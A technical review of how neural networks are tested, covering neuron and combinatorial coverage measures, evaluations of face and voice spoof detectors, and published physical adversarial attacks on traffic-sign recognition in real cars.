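An on/off threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's output. DeepGauge (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) is a set of finer measures based on the lowest and highest output that each neuron produced on the training data. Its k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, tests with outputs of 1, 3 and 9 cover three of its five sections. An output of 12 is outside the range, so it counts instead towards boundary coverage, which measures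 how many neurons go outside their training range during testing.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a criterion that aviation engineers use for critical software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. One version for networks checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in an adjacent layer. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation required grows with the number of pairs of tests times the square of the number of neurons. For 1,000 tests and a million neurons, that product is about 10^18.

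Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, compares the neuron outputs for a test input with those for the training inputs. The more the outputs differ, the more surprising the input. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and measures the share that the tests reach, so a test set needs inputs spread across the range from familiar to odd. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that testers can set an upper limit on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of a traffic sign classifier.

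In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a newer measure, NLC (short for Neural Coverage). It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, without using thresholds or sections. For a layer of m neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m². The network's total is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a good measure, and NLC was the only measure that met them all.

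Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't really a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The average is 0 and the variance is

(100 + 100) / 2 = 100

If two more tests give outputs of +5 and −5, the variance becomes

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

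The larger set contains everything in the smaller one but gets a lower score. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring tests that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the ±5 pair comes first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5, but if the ±10 pair comes first, it stays at 100.

To see whether this matters for real networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and recalculated NLC each time. For one ImageNet network, the lowest score was 10.42% below the highest. For three CIFAR-10 networks, the differences were between 0.84% and 4.22%. They also found that a network's last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so NLC mostly describes that layer, although it is meant to describe every layer. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when they have tested enough.

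Two of the reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also helped invent surprise adequacy, a rival measure. But anyone can check the arithmetic. Ordinary neuron coverage has neither fault, since adding inputs never lowers its value and the order of the inputs doesn't affect it.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A well-defined coverage measure may still not help find faults. The early evidence for these measures came largely from experiments in which researchers added adversarial examples, the usual stand-in for faults, to a test set and saw coverage rise. Chen and colleagues noticed that this also made the test set bigger. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%.

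They then compared equal-sized test sets with different proportions of adversarial images, using nine combinations of network and data. Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge measures generally did not rise clearly with the share of adversarial images or the share of errors. One form of surprise coverage did, to at least a moderate degree, in more than half of the combinations. Knowing how far a test departs from the training data therefore seems more useful than knowing which neurons it activates.

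Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that early tools aiming for high coverage had probably found faults because they searched for them much as an attacker would. DeepXplore's results with the coverage term switched off fit this explanation. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that these measures define, while natural inputs are very sparse in it. In initial experiments, they also saw no correlation between the coverage of a set of natural inputs and the number that the network misclassified.

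Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly. To raise or lower coverage, they added a term to two standard attack methods that rewards more even activity across a layer. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each and calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Only 2 were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images and errors that favoured certain classes.

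Most of these correlations were weak, so the results are better evidence that neuron coverage is unreliable than that it does harm. The added term also gives the search a second goal that competes with the attack, which may be enough to explain why average attack success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its strongest setting. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the target when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

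Yan and colleagues tried to repair networks by retraining them on inputs from coverage-guided tools. The retrained networks resisted the tool that had produced the inputs, but not standard attacks that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest. Networks trained on gradient attacks resisted those attacks but remained vulnerable to the coverage-guided tools. Across eight models and three datasets, higher coverage did not consistently correlate with greater robustness.

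*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), includes 19 studies that checked how well such methods work. These studies mostly found weak links between coverage and either robustness or fairness, and raising coverage did not necessarily reveal more errors. Surprise coverage again did better than measures based on neuron outputs. Neuron coverage does rise with the number of classes in a test set, particularly when there are few to begin with. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers had hardly tried any of these measures on large language models.

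*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a better neuron measure would solve the problem. Neurons respond to whatever the network learned in training, so a test set that activates all of them may have the same biases as the training set. For instance, a test set could activate every neuron in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and still include no pickup trucks.

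Kim and colleagues defend coverage by arguing that it differs from fault-finding, since a test set made up only of strange cases may expose many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested. Developers need both. In ordinary software, too, the link between code coverage and quality is disputed. Yan and colleagues consider it well supported, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research in which code coverage did not correlate with finding defects. Even so, the evidence so far doesn't clearly show what improves when a developer raises neuron coverage from 60% to 90%.

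### Counting combinations of conditions

Combination coverage depends only on the test inputs, not on what happens inside the network. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it for ordinary software, where many failures occur only when two or more conditions coincide. For example, a program might handle a long file name or a full disk correctly but crash when both occur together.

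Testers first list the conditions that matter and the values each can take. A t-way combination is a particular setting of t of these conditions, and t-way coverage is

number of t-way combinations in the tests / number of possible t-way combinations

Ten conditions with two values each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Each pair has four possible settings, so there are 180 two-way combinations. One test covers 45 of them, one for each pair. Testing every combination of all ten conditions would take 2^10 = 1,024 tests, but six well-chosen tests can cover all 180 two-way combinations. There are 120 × 8 = 960 three-way combinations.

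Kuhn, a NIST computer scientist, works through a smaller case in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*. Four tests set the two-valued conditions a, b, c and d to 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. These tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairwise combinations, or 79%. A coverage report can also list the five missing combinations. For example, b and c have the same value in all four tests, so the program was never run with different values for b and c. A tester can cover those cases with one or two more tests.

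Kuhn's larger example is a set of 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft with 82 variables. Even if every variable had only two values, there would be about 5 × 10^24 complete settings, so the tests covered almost none of them. Yet they missed only about 6% of the two-way combinations. Open-source tests for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, missed more than half of the two-way combinations and nearly all of the three-way ones. Kuhn treats the missing combinations as a measure of the risk that remains after testing, because nobody has shown that the software works for those combinations.

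The method transfers well to conditions such as weather and lighting, because people can name them, each has a handful of values, and testers can arrange or simulate them. For example, four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three types of road and three states of a road sign (clean, dirty or partly hidden) give 108 complete settings and 63 pairwise combinations. Twelve well-chosen tests can include all 63 pairs. If some test drives took place in rain and others at night, but none in rain at night, the report will list that combination as missing.

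But covering a combination of conditions once gives less assurance for a network than for ordinary software. A program that passes one test of a long file name on a full disk will often handle the next one in the same way, because the same instructions run. A network may get one picture of a dirty sign on a rainy night right and the next wrong, and there are vast numbers of such pictures. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that methods of this kind aim for diverse tests and don't predict how a combination of changes will affect the model.

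The meaning of 100% coverage also depends on how testers define the conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives the example of testing altered images together with altered questions. If testers treat each version of the image or question as a single value, full two-way coverage requires testing every image version with every question version. If they split each version into a type of change and a strength, they need fewer tests, but the guarantee is weaker. The study therefore evaluates a test set by the failures it exposes.

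### From pixels to learned features

Testers could measure two-way coverage on the pixels themselves, without choosing conditions, but a test set could then have complete coverage without a single recognisable object. The 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture form about 4.7 million pairs, and each pair has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible settings, which makes about 309 billion two-way combinations. Each picture contains about 4.7 million of these, so two million pictures of random static would very probably include them all.

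Raising t doesn't make this approach work. Nearly all failures in ordinary software involve only a few interacting conditions, but an adversarial change to a picture can involve thousands of colour values at once. Testers would then have to cover combinations of thousands of values, which is almost the same as testing every picture.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used four simpler features of MNIST digits. The first three were the digit itself, whether it normally contains a closed loop, and how dark the image is on average. The fourth came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. Cody and colleagues reduced that list to two numbers, which gave each image a position in a square, then divided the square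 into 25 regions and used the image's region as the feature.

In one experiment, a classifier was trained on 9,000 upright digits and tested on upright digits and on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. A rotated image counted as covered if every pair of feature values in it also occurred somewhere among the upright images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
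|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues say these results falsify the claim by Li and colleagues that coverage doesn't correlate with errors on natural inputs. Each time accuracy falls, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rises. The classifier also did much worse on images with a new pair of features than on the rest, so the method can pick out difficult tests without access to the network.

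The rebuttal is weaker than it sounds. Li and colleagues were writing about neurons inside a network, whereas Cody and colleagues compared features of two sets of images. Cody and colleagues argue that the data amount to the network's input layer, but a result for chosen features of the input doesn't show that neuron coverage works. The correlation is also based on only seven angles, and it disappears without the autoencoder feature, because rotation hardly changes the other features. The most useful measure for a tester, the share of rotated pairs that are new to the classifier, doesn't rise steadily. It is 7% both at 15 degrees, where accuracy is 95%, and at 75 degrees, where accuracy is 20%.

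Closing these gaps had mixed results. A classifier trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees did better on steeper rotations than one trained on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees alone, and its training set left fewer of the steeper images uncovered. It also had more training images, some at angles closer to those in the test. But when Cody and colleagues gave the upright classifier extra training on only the uncovered images from a new angle, its accuracy at that angle did not improve. They suggest those images may be too unusual to teach the network much about the ordinary ones.

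Input distribution coverage, a 2023 method that Kim and colleagues describe, goes further and takes all its features from an autoencoder, so people don't have to choose the conditions. It measures which combinations of these features a test set contains, and its scores correlate strongly with finding faults. But the autoencoder learns the features from a collection of data, and it may have no feature for a kind of input missing from that data.

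### Whether an attacker's region would show up

The case for coverage is strongest when nobody is attacking the network. A list of missing combinations shows a developer what to test next, which a clean test score does not. Making the list requires no access to the network, which matters to buyers such as governments that don't own the model they are testing. It also requires no correct answers until someone runs the new tests. Surprise coverage can pick out unusual inputs from a large unlabelled collection. Ordinary driving could also produce errors like the one on DeepXplore's darkened road picture.

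An attacker who makes tiny changes to an image can stay within what both methods count as covered. Yan and colleagues found that effective adversarial examples may not raise coverage, so a test set can score just as well without them. Combination coverage would miss them too if its conditions describe the scene, because shifting each colour value by a few steps doesn't change whether a photograph shows a clean sign on a dry day. In the MNIST study, without any attempt to fool it, the classifier correctly identified only 21% of the covered images at 90 degrees.

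These methods are better suited to detecting inputs unlike anything in the test. An odd input may push neuron activations outside the range seen in training or get a high surprise score. But someone has to supply the input first, and neither boundary coverage nor surprise coverage indicates which inputs to try. The upper limit on surprise could even help an attacker, who can show a traffic-sign camera an apple even though a test of performance on the road would reasonably leave apples out.

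Combination coverage can help with attacks once testers include them among the input conditions. Suppose the testers of a face lock list lighting, distance and glasses as conditions, and test every combination. Their coverage is 100%, even though they may never have tried a mask. If they add the type of forgery as a fourth condition, with masks as one of its values, the same calculation will show whether they have tested masks in dim light or only in bright light.

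## Face and voice recognition: kinds of forgery missing from the test

Testers of face and voice systems already try to cover different types of forgery, and an international standard defines an error rate for each type. These rates can differ widely within one product. In a US government test, one face algorithm caught every photograph held up to the camera but missed 42% of the attacks in each of two other categories.

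### Recognising a person and detecting a forgery

A biometric system compares a new sample of a face or voice with one that the person supplied at enrolment. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe a typical voice system, which they built for a public contest in detecting fake speech. A network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and its training makes recordings of the same person produce similar lists. To compare two lists a and b, the system calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

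similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as vectors. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and the system accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold. Face recognition works in much the same way.

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more rightful users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where accepting an impostor and rejecting a rightful user are equally common. For this voice system, it was 5% when impostors used their own voices and much higher when they used synthetic copies of users' voices. The network has learned to tell people apart, and a good copy of a voice resembles that voice whether or not a living person produced it.

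Many systems therefore add a separate detector, trained on genuine and forged samples, that scores how likely a sample is to be live. The system lets someone in only if both checks pass or a combined score is high enough. Forged faces include printed photographs, pictures on a screen and masks. Forged voices include replayed recordings, text-to-speech, and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's.

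Adding a detector doesn't help much if it fails to recognise the forgeries. Wang and colleagues scored complete systems on a scale that penalises rejecting real users, accepting ordinary impostors and accepting forgeries, so lower is better. Their voice system scored 0.687 without a detector and 0.681 with AASIST, a detector that had done well in earlier contests. The best entry under the same data rules scored 0.281.

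### Error rates for each type of attack

The rules for testing such detectors are in part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3. A "presentation attack instrument" is the photograph, mask or other thing that the attacker presents, and instruments of the same kind form a "species". Testers calculate two error rates:

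- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks using one species that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that it rejects as attacks.

Each APCER covers one species, so it gives no direct information about any other. The standard recommends repeated rounds of testing to find forgeries that work. It also includes a classification that can help testers notice an omission, but this covers only attack types already known.

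Suppose testers try three types of attack on a face detector, 1,000 times each, and later try 100 attacks with a new kind of mask.

| Attack type | Attacks | Missed | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Photographs on a screen | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Paper masks | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| New masks | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Without the new masks, the detector misses 15 of 3,000 attacks, or 0.5%, and its worst rate for any one species is 0.8%. Adding the new masks raises the pooled rate only to 75 out of 3,100, or 2.4%, because they make up so few of the attacks. The plain average of the four rates is 15.4%. Only the separate rate for the new masks shows that an attacker with one would get past the detector about 60% of the time. For this reason some researchers report the highest APCER among the species, as *ℓp-Norm Multiple Kernel One-Class Fisher Null-Space* (2020)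 does for a face detector.

Averages hide weak spots in real detectors too. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.60% for a speech detector over 16 types of attack, but the rates for individual types ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%.

### NIST's test of 82 face algorithms

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST, using about 20,000 attacks in nine categories and 21,000 genuine samples. The algorithms analyzed existing pictures and videos, so they couldn't rely on prompting a user to blink or on a special sensor. All 82 were tested on detecting impersonation, using five of the categories. Of these, 27 were also tested on detecting people hiding their identity, using all nine.

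Ngan and colleagues named only three categories, each of which several developers could detect well: photographs on paper or a screen, flexible silicone masks, and protective masks worn for health reasons. They withheld the others to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test. The table gives APCER for impersonation in still images, with each algorithm set to reject 1% of genuine faces. The algorithm idrnd-001 comes from the US company ID R&D.

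| Attack type | Images | Best algorithm | Tenth-best | idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 10% |
| Silicone masks | 207 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 59% | 42% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 42% |
| Photographs | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Photographs, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% |

If NIST had tested only photographs and silicone masks, idrnd-001 would have missed about 0.4% of the attacks. It missed about 25% of all the images in the table, largely because nearly half of them were type 7. A bank could not use either figure to predict how often the software would fail against the bank's own attackers, who may all use the same method.

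The zoomed-in photographs show how narrow an attack type can be. In the ordinary photographs, the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were usually visible. Ngan and colleagues zoomed in until neither was visible, and error rates rose for every algorithm. Alice-001, one of the four algorithms that had missed none of the ordinary photographs, fell out of the top ten, which means it missed about 6% or more. Some detectors were probably relying on the edges and hands, which an attacker can keep out of the picture.

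A perfect score can also rest on few samples. The best algorithm missed none of the 207 silicone-mask images, but by the rule of three its true miss rate on such images could still be as high as 1.4%. Even that limit assumes the images are independent, which they aren't if many show the same few masks.

*Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, published by the trade publication Biometric Update, concluded from the results that businesses can be confident the best software catches most spoofs. That is fair for photographs, but only four of the 82 algorithms missed less than 40% of type 4 spoofs. All nine categories were also publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm in every impersonation category, so businesses could reduce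 some of these weaknesses by combining products.

### Synthetic speech from unfamiliar methods

The ASVspoof contest deliberately includes unfamiliar forgeries in its test. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) analysed entries from 53 teams in the latest contest. The organisers supplied speech from eight forgery methods for training, eight others for development and 16 others for the final test. However, at least half of the 16 were variants of development methods or built on them. Seven of the 16 also altered the audio specifically to fool a detector or a voice-matching system.

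In the closed condition, teams could train their detectors only on the supplied data. AASIST and RawNet2, which had worked well on earlier ASVspoof data, had equal error rates of 29% and 36%, while the best entry reached 8.61%. In the open condition, teams could also use large speech models trained on other data, and the best entry reached 2.59%.

The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was MaryTTS, an older system that joins together snippets of recorded speech. All eight spoofing methods in the training data generated speech with neural networks. The easiest to detect were two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample. A forgery therefore doesn't have to be advanced to get past a detector, and may only need to differ from the training examples. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest to detect, and the hardest was YourTTS, a neural system that anyone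 can download.

Equal error rates make detectors look somewhat better than they are, because testers choose the threshold after seeing the right answers. Wang and colleagues also scored the entries at a threshold fixed in advance, and there the best open entry would have accepted every forgery. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but the threshold was meant for a different scale and lay below all of them. The rules had not required teams to use that scale, and a simple conversion fixed most of the problem. Still, a customer who installed such a detector without checking would have had no protection.

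Four of the top five open teams then ran their detectors on older ASVspoof collections and on In-the-Wild, a set of real and fake recordings of public figures. The detectors' equal error rates had been between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample from the new contest. On the other sets, every rate but one (6.85%) was above 10%, and the highest was 26.63%. All four detectors had rates above 10% even on the forgeries from 2015.

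More varied training data helped only up to a point. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. Training on the newest data alone gave a pooled error rate of 15.20%. Adding the 2015 data lowered it to 12.65%, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.09%.

### Forgeries collected from real use

Contest organisers make their own forgeries, which may differ from those that people encounter. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered suspicious media that people had flagged on social media or sent to a free checking service in 2024. The collection has 56.5 hours of audio, 45 hours of video and 1,975 images, from 88 websites.

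They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The audio results were:

| Detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on the 2024 collection | AUC after retraining |
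|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

On average, AUC fell by 48% for audio, 50% for video and 45% for images. New forgery methods probably explain only part of the drop, because the collection also differs from older test sets in language, background noise and recording quality. Even after retraining, the audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which makers of fakes often add.

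The results probably overstate the failure rate on everyday recordings, since people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The labeling may also have inflated the measured accuracy of commercial audio detectors. When the researchers couldn't trace an audio clip to its source, they called it fake only if they could hear signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The best commercial audio detector was 89% accurate, and no commercial product reached 90% for any kind of media.

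Retraining appeared to do little for images, partly because of how it was done. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the same image detectors more carefully and raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%.

At least one detector has remained accurate on newer forgeries. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports a speech detector that was 95.5% accurate in a 2021 study with 13 forgery systems and 94.5% accurate in a 2026 study with 138. Its accuracy stayed above 84% for each of the ten families of speech generator. Human listeners recognised 71% of the fakes in the later study.

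### Holding out whole attack types

Researchers can estimate how a detector will handle an unfamiliar forgery by leaving one type out of training, then testing on that type. *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fisher Vector based Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) did this with 13 types of attack, including silicone masks, transparent masks and makeup. Performance on unknown attacks depended on which attacks were in the training set, so no single figure can describe how well a detector handles them.

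*Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that results for speech also varied widely across 13 attacks missing from training. Several of the largest drops were for voice conversion. A version of the model trained on more types of attack was more consistent.

Tests of this kind give developers a warning before release, which a test on familiar types can't do. But the held-out attack is always one the researchers already have. An attacker's new method may differ more from the training data than any two of the 13 types differ from each other.

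### Learning only from genuine samples

Some developers train a one-class detector, which learns what genuine samples look like and rejects anything too different. In principle, this avoids having to list every forgery. But genuine samples also vary, for example with new cameras and lighting, and a good forgery may differ from genuine samples less than they differ from each other.

*Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) tested a new detector against the best earlier one-class method on four collections of faces. The average of the error rates for attacks and genuine faces ranged from 7.3% to 21.6% for the new detector, compared with 10.0% to 23.4% for the earlier method. The new rates are an improvement but are still far too high for a bank.

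Ignoring known forgeries also wastes information. In *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020), a one-class detector performed worst of the detectors compared when the test attacks were familiar. The paper's own system used known attacks to learn which features to measure, then fitted its final classifier to genuine faces only. When the only attacks in training were flat, its error rate on three-dimensional attacks such as masks was 9.7%. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) also reported poor results from a one-class classifier alone. Its combination of classifiers had an equal error rate of 2.4% on unseen prints and screen replays, compared with 6.0% for an earlier method.

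Genuine samples seem most useful for adapting a detector to a new setting. They are easy to collect, since every customer supplies one at enrolment. In one experiment from *One-Class Knowledge Distillation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a detector moved to a new setting had an average error of 39.9%. Using genuine faces from that setting cut it to 14.7%.

### Testing again with new forgeries

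Regular retesting can't prevent a new forgery from succeeding the first time, but it can help developers learn about it sooner. The ASVspoof contests, which began in 2015, have done this for speech. Without the latest contest, developers would have had only the excellent scores from earlier ones by which to judge AASIST and RawNet2.

Other tests run more often. NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluates software that detects blended photographs of two people, and NIST updated its report in January 2026 after receiving a new algorithm. The audio company Podonos published results for speech detectors five times between May and October 2026, according to the references in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting the October winner. A different company led in September, and 13 systems had scored above 95% by the end of October.

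Frequent reports are of limited use if the test forgeries stay the same, because developers can improve their scores without getting better at detecting new ones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that ASVspoof 2021, In-the-Wild and Deepfake-Eval-2024 contain no speech from several newer generators, such as Dia2 and Maya1. Even monthly retests on all three datasets would not show whether a detector can recognise speech from those generators.

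## Road vehicles and robots: altered signs, false depth and laser signals

A car's camera captures the same road sign many times as the car approaches, from changing distances and angles and in whatever light there is. To hide the sign, an attacker has to fool the car over much of the approach, using an alteration that still works when printed and placed outdoors. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about how easy this is, partly because some test a network alone and others test the whole car. Cars and robots also measure distance with cameras or laser scanners, and an attacker can interfere with that measurement before a network interprets the data.

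Developers test cars largely by driving them, and a long enough drive will include plenty of dirty signs, striped fences and bad light. Some of the inputs used in these attacks could appear by chance on such a drive, but others almost certainly would not.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two networks that classify road signs. The first covered the 17 most common signs in a US collection and was 91% accurate on its test set. The second covered German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. It also correctly classified 99.4% of the team's own 181 photographs of stop signs.

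The researchers knew both networks' parameters and used them to design stickers and posters that would cause a particular wrong answer. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees from the shortest distance but only head-on from 25 feet or more. They also filmed some of the signs with a smartphone while driving towards them at up to 20 mph, and ran the network on every tenth frame.

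| Altered sign | Network | Intended wrong label | Success from 15 positions | Success in video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | US | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, graffiti-like stickers | US | Speed limit 45 | 67% | – |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | US | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign, altered arrow | US | Stop | 73% | – |

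The US network classified the unaltered signs correctly in all of these conditions. The table counts an attack as successful only when the network gave the label the attacker intended, so it understates some of the errors. For example, the network misclassified the altered right-turn sign from all 15 positions, but classified it as a stop sign from only 11.

The researchers also made the attack easier by cropping each picture by hand, so that the sign was positioned as it had been in the pictures they used to design the stickers. When they cropped almost at random instead, the abstract stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on the US network and 60% on the German one. The networks still gave a wrong label of some kind 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

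A car's camera images don't come cropped to the sign, so the car first has to find the sign in the scene, usually with a network called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which used data from the sticker team, reached the conclusion stated in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

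Road testing would certainly include signs with graffiti, and the researchers made their alterations look like graffiti because people tend to ignore it. But unlike ordinary graffiti, their pattern was computed from the network's parameters. Random noise had little effect on the digit networks in 2013, and a network could similarly classify thousands of naturally defaced signs correctly and still fail on one with a computed pattern.

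### The same attacks on cars in the showroom

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one production car in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to the car's neural network. It was natural to assume other cars had the same problem.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked this by borrowing or renting four recent car models from best-selling US brands. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, which gave five combinations of car and sign. The researchers tried three published methods of hiding a sign. Because manufacturers keep their networks secret, the researchers had to design the attacks on public ones, using two for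 each method. That made 30 combinations, and they tried each one three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two fooled the car every time, so 6 of the 90 runs succeeded, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar networks. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, and neither attack worked against that car's reading of speed limits.

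The published success rates did not predict which methods would fool a car. The sticker method from 2017 had the lowest published rate on unfamiliar networks, at 18.9%, yet it was one of the two that worked. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car of an unnamed model.

Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 20. Eighty-four failures across 28 combinations are much better evidence that success is uncommon overall. The tests took place in bright sun, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park, so they did not cover rain, darkness or normal speeds.

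Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three methods because nobody had released the code. Their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks from the original papers, so poor rebuilding doesn't seem to explain the failures. Their claim to represent at least 33.2% of US sales of cars with sign recognition is more doubtful. That figure counts every car sold in 2023 by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

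### Cars that remember signs

One likely reason for the low success rate is that many cars store the signs they have detected. Wang and colleagues showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four car models still behaved as if the sign were there, in every run. Ordinary frame-to-frame object tracking typically drops a lost object within three seconds.

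To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack works at each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of making a fake sign register = 1 − (1 − x)^m

The second formula applies because a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If x is 50% and there are five moments, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time but gets a fake one accepted about 97% of the time. Averaging over the frames would give 50% for both attacks.

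Wang and colleagues then tested the three methods, RP2 and the later SIB and FTE, outdoors against the networks they were designed for, and estimated how a memory would change the results. RP2, the sticker method, worked on practically every frame taken from 20 to 30 metres away, but on only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car with a memory would therefore probably recognise the sign before passing it.

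| Method | Published success on unfamiliar networks | Runs that fooled a car | Average over frames, network known | Estimate with memory, network known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

On six unfamiliar public networks, the average over frames was 39.1% and the estimate with memory was 12.6%, which is much closer to the 6.67% on real cars than the published average was.

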